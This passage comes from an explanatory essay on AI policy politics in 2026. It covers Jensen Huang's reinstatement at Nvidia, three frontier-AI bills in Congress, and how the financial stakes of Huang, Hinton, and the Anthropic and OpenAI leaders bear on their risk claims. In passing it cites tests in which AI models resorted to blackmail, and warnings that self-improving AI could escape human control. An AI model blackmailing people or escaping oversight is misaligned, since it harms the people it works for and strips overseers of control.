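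Nvidia's board initially refused to take Huang back. On 20 November, Combs reported that Trump thought Huang deserved a second chance, and on 22 November Trump wrote that reinstating him would be best for the company and the country. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day, according to Orton (2026) in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

Trump claimed credit for the reinstatement, telling CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The board's own statement, which cited the government's input, is good evidence for his claim. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Vice President JD Vance spoke to Huang at Trump's request. According to the report, Vance also helped get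 the board assurances that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security and that he was not facing criminal charges.

Here, though, Trump influenced Nvidia rather than Huang influencing AI policy. It might even weaken Huang as an adviser, because a chief executive who owes his job partly to the president will find it harder to tell him he is wrong.

Trump's reasons are also relevant to Hinton's remark. Friendship was probably one of them, since Huang testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. Nvidia's shares had also fallen after Huang left. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether this had played a part, Trump answered "Probably so", though he said the long term mattered more. During Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December, Trump wrote that he did not want to preside over a financial collapse. In *Trump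 hands the tech bros control over policy*, Porter (2026) mentions that Trump owns Nvidia stock but is more frightened by another explanation, that the administration considers the company indispensable to American AI.

If Porter is right, much of what looks like Huang's personal influence comes with his job. Any chief executive of the world's most valuable company would get the president's attention, and Trump would have reasons to protect its sales even if he didn't like the person running it. A long absence might have shown whether Nvidia could get the same treatment under someone else, but Huang was gone for less than two weeks.

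His return did not end the government's investigations either. Newsroom America reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors, and that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation involving Megaspeed. The newsletter writer Evans (2026) says in *Live Updates* that on the day Huang got his job back, the Commerce Department was planning to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that need a licence to buy certain American technology. A Justice Department official said in December that there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

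### What Congress could do

Trump needs Congress to make AI laws, and Hinton has access to some of its members. News Tomato reported on 24 September that he had recently given them a closed briefing, in which he set a one-year deadline for safeguards. The report doesn't give the exact date or name the members who attended, so it is difficult to connect the briefing to any particular bill.

Congress has become much less friendly to Huang. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that members of both parties were "of one mind" about national security. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put security at risk for profit. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with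 Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the law. He also defended selling older chips there if the government permits it, which the Republican senator Katie Britt called "totally unacceptable".

The committee is also seeking testimony from the officials who approved the H20 and H200 sales. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that it authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. If Lutnick and other officials have to explain their decisions under oath, the public may learn how much Huang's meetings with Trump mattered.

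Supporting Huang has hurt Trump politically. Political Wire's *The High Political Cost of Trump’s Loyalty to Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report about a backlash from voters who fear for their jobs and think politicians are giving insiders special deals. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, AI doesn't seem to have decided many races outside some local contests, but strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

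By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so they go against the executive order that Huang and much of the industry had wanted.

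- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

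The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the slowdown Hinton supports. It goes further than Amodei's first step because the government, rather than the company, would send in the evaluators. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if it passed in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028, well after the one-year deadline Hinton reportedly gave Congress.

None of the three bills is law, and Trump could veto any of them. Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to override him, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Huang has lost sympathy among Republican senators over exports to China, but a senator who wants to stop chip smuggling may still oppose a limit on American AI development. As long as Trump can veto a bill, Huang can protect the industry from new rules just by keeping Trump on his side. Even if a bill became law, the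 new regulator would be part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president chooses.

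## Do the speakers' financial interests discredit their claims?

Huang told CBS that people who stir up fear about AI "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and NDTV said Hinton had essentially called Huang a profiteer. Huang and the heads of the AI companies have enormous sums at stake, far more than Hinton. Whether this counts against what they say depends on the kind of claim. For the AI companies, it also depends on whether they gain more by playing the risk up or down, which is hard to work out.

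### What Nvidia and Huang could lose

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres, which now mostly means AI, brought in $107.6 billion of that, or 93%. More than half of the data centre revenue came from "hyperscale" customers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's income therefore depends heavily on those companies' spending plans.

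Huang owned between 3% and 4% of Nvidia's shares in 2025. The company was worth $3.6 trillion in mid-November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If Huang still held his shares then, they were worth between $108 billion and $144 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would have cost him more than $10 billion.

AI companies buy chips both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. A slowdown would mainly reduce demand for training, though demand for running models might also grow more slowly if there were fewer improvements to attract new users. If data centre sales fell by 20%, Nvidia would lose about $21.5 billion of revenue a quarter and, at its current gross margin of about 75%, about $16 billion of profit before tax. Its purchase commitments to suppliers have also risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer.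 That is more than three times the latest quarter's revenue, and if orders dropped suddenly, Nvidia might have to pay for parts it could not use.

But not every slowdown would hurt Nvidia. Huang told Ezra Klein that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold, and a chip costs the same whether a company uses it to train a model or to test one. He benefits financially when people use more computing power, so it suits him to support safety testing and oppose a speed limit, as he does. Someone who honestly believed that engineers can make AI safe would take the same position, so we can't tell from it whether he is moved by financial interest or by belief.

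### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, more than any company had raised in a first sale of shares. ABC News reports that the shares closed at $97.17 that day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion.

The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. Their pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). On those figures they would keep $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. The pledge makes personal greed a less convincing explanation for what they say, but they still have an interest in the share price, because they will have more to give away if it rises.

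The company itself needs to grow. Kennedy points out that it has yet to make a net profit and has committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure. OpenAI is still privately owned, but it sells similar products to similar customers, so most of what follows also applies to it.

### Do warnings help the companies that give them?

A company's warning that its technology might escape human control can also work as an advertisement, because customers and investors may conclude that the technology is extremely capable. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* describes Anthropic's essays, and its models that are supposedly too good to release, as "marketing gold" ahead of the listing.

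Warnings did not prevent a record sale. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Kennedy that buying the shares felt like catching "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before something worse happened. If many investors thought like that, fear helped to sell the shares. But nobody knows what investors would have paid if Amodei had said nothing. American companies must also disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and investors can sue a company that hides one, so some warnings are a legal precaution.

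Warnings can also lead to rules that burden smaller rivals. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $50 million a year on evaluation. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for one that takes in $100 million. The large company might welcome the law even if it did nothing for safety.

Huang told CBS, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," Hong reports. Huang is partly right, because Amodei's proposal would need antitrust waivers. But Amodei also wants permanent outside evaluators, which would be a new burden on Anthropic.

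A real slowdown would reduce the companies' sales, since customers pay for better models. It might also save them money, because they would not have to replace their models so quickly. The table uses invented figures for one company to show how these effects could combine.

| What happens | Sales | Spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company races | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Every company slows down, and this one can cut its spending | 85 | 55 | 30 |
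| Every company slows down, but this one has to pay for data centres it has already ordered | 85 | 90 | −5 |
| Only this company slows down | 50 | 55 | −5 |

With these numbers, a joint slowdown triples the company's profit if it can cancel its orders and produces a loss if it can't. An outsider who doesn't know the contract terms can't tell whether the company would gain.

Altman's change of position shows how little financial interest alone can explain. Hong notes that Altman argued that regulation would hinder AI companies before he joined the calls for a slowdown. OpenAI wanted to make money throughout. Its circumstances may have changed, or Altman may have changed his view of the danger, but the fact that he runs an AI company does not show which.

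### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before the listing, critics of Anthropic published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

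The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. It had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories disagree about much else. They include Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%; Thomas Dietterich, who thought the AI Impacts survey was slanted towards doom; and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Hinton was not among the first signatories.

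The Center's specific charges are easier to check than the claim about Anthropic's character. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, lists three:

- Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as one of its main advantages.
- In February 2026 it dropped its promises to pause on its own from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments.
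- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic had answered the second charge months earlier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors carried on, Fortune (2026) reported in June. The company called the change a practical response to new circumstances, not a concession to market pressure. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, after Jacob Coxon accused the company of gambling with people's lives, it said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the policy is a weaker defence now that Anthropic has loosened it.

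Kaplan's argument is reasonable if rivals really would carry on, and the same reasoning keeps companies racing in a prisoner's dilemma. It is also very convenient, since it lets a company do the profitable thing as long as anyone else is doing it. Hinton is unconvinced by a version of it. In November he told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic talks about the dangers, but he doubted that the right reason to press on was that China might get there first.

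Some of the signatories have financial interests too. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which Nvidia announced an agreement to buy, and several others run AI companies. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it would gain a little from the success of a company whose warnings Huang dismisses. These interests don't affect whether Anthropic dropped its promises to pause, which anyone can check by comparing the two versions of its policy.

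Even if every charge in the statement is true, Anthropic's warning could still be correct. A doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer. Many of the signatories are angry with Anthropic because they think the danger is real. Samrat X and Sharma likewise argue that AI executives in general may be trying to fool the public and that AI may still kill everyone.

### Does Hinton have anything to gain?

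Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He gave up a senior job, but he was 75 and also spoke of wanting to retire, so he sacrificed less than a younger researcher would have.

Hinton still has some connections with the industry. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses, named him as an investor in 2021, and CuspAI, which uses AI to design materials, named him as an adviser in 2024. He may also own Google shares from his ten years there. Most of these interests would give him a reason to promote AI. Cohere is a possible exception, because it might catch up more easily if the leading developers slowed down. But that would be a very indirect way to make money, and he warns about AI in general, including the kind Cohere sells.

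Reputation also gives both men a reason to stick to what they have said, whether or not they were right. Hinton's warnings have made him far better known to the public than his research did, and he would be embarrassed to withdraw them. Huang would be embarrassed to withdraw his "0%" too.

### When a motive matters

A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to trust them less when they ask to be believed without giving evidence, because the listener then has to rely on their honesty and judgement. If they give an argument, the listener can check it, and owning Nvidia shares doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

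Huang's figure of zero belongs in the first group. He offered no calculation for it, so it is persuasive largely because of his position, which comes with at least $100 billion of Nvidia shares. The figure therefore deserves much less weight. His financial interest matters less for his argument that companies can fix containment failures by spending more on verification, because other people can count the failures and see whether they become rarer.

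Hinton has much less money at stake than Huang, but his 10–20% is also an unsupported guess. Anyone who doubts the blackmail tests he cites, however, can repeat them. Anthropic ran the tests and might benefit if people think its models are cunning, but it published its method and tested its rivals' models as well as its own.

A company's financial motive still matters a little for measurements, because it can affect which ones the company publishes. Anthropic could in principle run ten tests and report only the most dramatic. Readers can fairly ask what other tests it ran, and this is one reason to have third-party evaluators choose some of the tests.

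### Speaking against one's own interest

People usually give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Huang would have a 95% chance of publicly dismissing the risk if it were negligible and, because he sells chips, an 80% chance even if it were serious. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after hearing him dismiss the risk, raise their confidence that it is negligible from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. The increase is small because he would probably have dismissed the risk either way.

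If he had called the risk serious, the listener's confidence that it is serious should have risen from 50% to 80%. On the same assumptions, he would say so 20% of the time if the risk were serious and 5% of the time if it were negligible, and 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) is 80%.

Huang has come closer to speaking against his financial interest than his critics usually mention. His remark to Klein about shutting down labs that can't contain their experiments concerned some of the biggest users of his chips. But he does not expect labs to fail at containment, so he risked little by making the remark.

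The same calculation is much harder for Amodei and Altman. It requires estimating how likely they would be to warn people if there were no danger, which depends on whether warnings make their companies money. We learn almost nothing from the warnings if they are good advertising, but they are strong evidence that the executives are sincere if they frighten customers and lead to costly regulation. The effects probably differ by audience. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic is losing allies who helped to make it, so its talk of safety has not kept everyone's support.

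Some statements are hard to explain as marketing. When Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's warning in September, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Fortune (2026). The warning about extinction might impress an investor, but admitting that there is no plan is unlikely to, particularly with a stock market listing approaching. Hubinger might want a bigger budget for alignment, which is his own field. Still, he was criticising his employer in public, and the simplest explanation is that he believes what he said, though he could be wrong about the odds.

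Actions can be better evidence of a company's sincerity than statements if they require it to give something up. Anthropic gives up some secrecy and some control over bad news when it lets evaluators into the company, so this is better evidence than an essay. Dropping its promise to pause is evidence against its sincerity. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model while its rivals released theirs, its warnings would be much harder to explain as marketing.
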